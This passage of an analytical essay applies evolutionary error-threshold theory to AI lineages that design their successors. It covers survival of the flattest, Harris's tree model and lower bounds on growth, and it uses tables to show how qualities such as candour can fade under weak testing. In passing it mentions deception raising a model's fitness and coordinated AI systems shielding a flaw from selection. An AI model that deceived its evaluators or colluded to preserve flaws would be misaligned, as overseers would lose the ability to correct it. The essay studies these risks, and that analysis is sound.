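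No study has mapped such a landscape for AI designs. If most flaws reduce quality slightly and independently of one another, quality would decline gradually as flaws became more frequent. If a design works only when all its parts are right, the landscape would be closer to Eigen's peak.

### Survival of the flattest

A high error rate can also change which design wins. On a narrow fitness peak, small changes greatly reduce fitness, so most descendants of the best design are much worse than it is. On a broad peak, descendants stay nearly as fit as the best design there. A design on a lower but broader peak can therefore win, which biologists call survival of the flattest.

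Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth of a population on a smooth, bell-shaped peak:

height × [2 / (2 + v + √(v² + 4v))]^(d/2)

Here v is the square of the typical size of a change divided by the width of the peak, and d is the number of directions in which designs can vary. The table uses d = 2.

| Typical size of a change | Growth on a peak of height 10 and width 1 | Growth on a peak of height 6 and width 5 |
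|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) shows that crossing an error threshold is a special case of survival of the flattest. A type's effective fitness is its rate of reproduction multiplied by its copying accuracy. At the threshold, the best sequence and its mutants have the same effective fitness, and beyond it the mutants have more. Selection therefore continues, but it favours the types that errors harm least.

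In 2005 Wilke knew of no experiment that had unequivocally shown the effect in viruses. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues confirmed it with two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (2007). The effect also occurs in software. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes contests between self-copying programs descended from a common ancestor, some adapted to low mutation rates and others to high ones. At high enough mutation rates, the less fit but more robust programs won every time. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, neural networks that copied themselves with many mutations evolved so that fewer mutations were lethal.

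Populations on flatter fitness peaks outcompete those on steeper ones only when the error rate is high. In simulations described in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, populations on steep peaks beat those on flat ones in every contest but one, and in that one the steep population was very close to its error threshold. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* treats the rate at which populations on flatter peaks start to win as separate from the error threshold, because a population beyond that rate can still stay on a lower peak.

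For AI lineages, this suggests that heavy redesign would favour traits that persist through it. A safeguard that further training rarely removes could outlast a stricter one that training often removes, and a flaw that is equally hard to remove would have the same advantage. Harris warns against applying the formula itself to AI because it assumes that changes are equally likely in either direction, whereas changes go in one direction when a system designs its successor.

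### Harris's tree of programs

Harris therefore replaces the landscape with a tree. Each program is a point on the tree, with branches to the successors it might design. No branch leads back to an earlier program. A design matrix, Q, gives the probability that each program proposes each possible successor. People control fitness, f, which is the computing resources they allocate to a program's descendants, but not Q, which depends only on how the program runs.

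Suppose the first program has a fitness of 2 and is equally likely to design program A or program B. The next generation then contains one unit of A and one of B. If people give A a fitness of 3 and B a fitness of 1, the generation after that contains three units of A's successors and one of B's. The total doubles from two units to four because the average fitness of A and B is 2. In general, each generation's total is the previous generation's total multiplied by its average fitness.

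A program's long-run success depends on the average growth factor per generation of all its descendants, which Harris calls the lineage exponent. A program with a fitness of 3 whose descendants all have a fitness of 1 will have three units of descendants after ten generations. A program with a fitness of 1 whose descendants all have a fitness of 2 will have 512.

Nothing in the model so far makes fitness rise. If each program can design only one successor, and each successor has half the fitness of its parent, fitness falls below a thousandth of its starting value in ten generations and approaches zero. Selection cannot prevent this decline because there are no alternative successors to select among.

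Harris admits that this example seems odd, since a capable program would presumably not design worse ones, but adds that a temporary fall in fitness might be necessary for later success. Some search programs rely on such falls. *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations* (2016) analyses a population stuck on a fitness peak that is not the highest. With a high enough mutation rate, some members fall off the peak and start improving elsewhere.

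The mathematician John von Neumann described a different threshold for machines that build machines. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, he argued that machines below a critical complexity can build only simpler ones, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. This threshold concerns what a machine can build, so a lineage above it could still decline if its machines built equally good successors too rarely.

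### A floor under long-run growth

Harris's next result depends on that frequency. Suppose every program has at least a probability η of designing a successor whose fitness is no lower than its own. Harris proves that long-run growth is then at least

η × f*

where f* is the best reachable fitness, or the limit that reachable fitness approaches.

The proof counts only the successors that are no worse than their parents. With η at 0.2, a program with a fitness of 10 leaves at least two units of such successors. Each of them has a fitness of at least 10 and does the same, so the group at least doubles every generation. Averaged over many generations, the whole population must grow at least as fast, but its average fitness need not converge. In one of Harris's examples, it alternates between two values forever.

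The product η × f* resembles Eigen's σe^(−uL), or the product that Bull and colleagues call the replacement rate, which is fitness multiplied by the fraction of offspring without mutations. In all three, a high rate of reproduction can make up for frequent failures. But η also counts successors that differ completely from their parent, provided they are as good, so it requires no sequence length or per-site error rate. Eigen's product determines whether the best type persists, while Harris's gives only a minimum for the population as a whole, so a value below 1 does not mean that the population will shrink.

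A special case of the tree does have a threshold. Suppose the best designs have a fitness of σ, all others have a fitness of 1, and a lineage that loses the best quality never regains it. The best designs multiply by ησ each generation, while the number of other designs does not fall. The best designs therefore keep a lasting share of the population only if ησ is above 1.

| Advantage of the best designs (σ) | Share of their successors that must be as good |
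|---|---|
| 10 | more than 10% |
| 2 | more than 50% |
| 1.1 | more than 91% |
| 1.02 | more than 98% |

If developers or chance sometimes restore the lost quality, the threshold is no longer strict, as with back mutation in biology.

### Keeping an unchanged copy

Harris's strongest result, like the result about deception, assumes η-locking, which means that every program has at least a probability η of leaving a locked copy of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to f*, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to f*.

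Locking removes the error threshold because failed redesign reduces a locked line by the factor η only once, when the line forms. After that, the line grows by its full fitness. With σ = 10 and η = 5%, ησ is only 0.5, and without locking the best designs make up less than 1% of the population after three generations. If the 5% are locked copies, they make up 84%. A smaller η would delay the locked line's takeover but not prevent it.

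Self-copying RNA has a similar advantage over bacteria. *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* notes that an RNA molecule can remain after others have copied it, while a bacterium disappears when it divides into two daughters. The paper's model assumes that the RNA molecule remains, so the model has no extinction threshold of the kind that applies to bacteria. Developers who save a model's weights likewise keep the original when they make new versions. But a locked copy in Harris's model also keeps receiving resources, so a saved file would not have the same effect if nobody tested it against newer models or built on it.

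The drawback of locking is that the population eventually consists almost entirely of copies that no longer change. This matters little if they are already near the best reachable fitness. But the theorem fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new design may be so successful that it swamps every earlier locked copy, even though most of its own successors are worthless. With η at 10%, nearly 90% of a generation could have a fitness of zero while average fitness climbed. Harris does not know whether average fitness could also keep returning to low levels.

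### What fitness leaves out

In these theorems, fitness may not match the benefit people receive, for instance when deception raises fitness. Harris treats benefit as a separate quantity whose average may depend on fitness. If that average changes smoothly with fitness and stays within limits, expected benefit converges to its value at the best reachable fitness, though that value could still be low. If a single bad program could cause unlimited harm, convergence would not be enough, because even a tiny remaining share of such programs could outweigh the good the others do.

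Harris calls the model extremely simplified. AI systems in it do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people do, and they cannot change how they design successors after seeing how other systems fare. The tree also rules out merging code and reusing parts of earlier systems, which developers do routinely. Borrowing a sound part from another lineage could restore a lost quality, but coordinated systems could protect a flaw from selection.

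The mathematics also describes expected shares of an infinitely large population. A company that builds one successor per generation cannot rely on η in the same way, because even with η at 90%, that successor has a 10% chance of being worse than its parent.

### Where a threshold could still arise

*Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift* (2020) finds a sharp threshold in some search programs that improve strings of bits by random mutation and selection. In these programs, offspring replace all their parents, so the best string found so far can be lost. If good strings leave even slightly fewer offspring than a critical number, the time needed to find the best string grows faster than any power of the string's length. The programs randomly mutate strings of fixed length, as Eigen's theory assumes, but lineages that change by redesign also need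 good versions to leave enough offspring.

Suppose a company builds n successors in each generation, keeps one and discards the parent. If the parent has some desirable quality, each successor has it with probability η; otherwise, none does. The table gives the chance that the lineage still has the quality after nine generations if the company uses a perfect test to choose a successor that has it whenever one exists.

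| η | 1 successor | 10 successors | 100 successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | practically certain | practically certain |
| 50% | 0.2% | 99% | practically certain |
| 10% | 1 in a billion | 2% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | practically zero | practically zero | 2% |

The outcome depends mainly on n × η, the average number of good successors. When this number is 1, the lineage almost always loses the quality within nine generations, and when it is 5, the lineage almost always keeps the quality. This is close to a threshold, but defining it doesn't require a sequence length or an error rate per site. More successors help here because keeping only the best of a larger number makes selection stronger, whereas in Eigen's theory a larger population does not help.

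If the company also kept the parent as a candidate, a perfect test would prevent any loss, whatever the value of η. Without a test, the company would have to choose at random, so the figures for one successor would apply even if it built 100.

A threshold-like limit therefore requires repeated redesign, no old versions among the candidates, and a test too weak to identify the successors that have kept the quality. Frontier companies save their models and test new ones, so they are unlikely to meet these conditions for qualities they measure well, such as programming skill. They could meet them for a quality such as candour about mistakes, if their tests barely measured it and they always built on the newest model. If candid models had only a 2% advantage in selection, more than 98% of their successors would have to stay candid for the quality to last. If the tests did not measure candour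 at all, no rate of loss would be safe, and candour would fade as fast as redesign removed it, unless redesign also restored it by chance.
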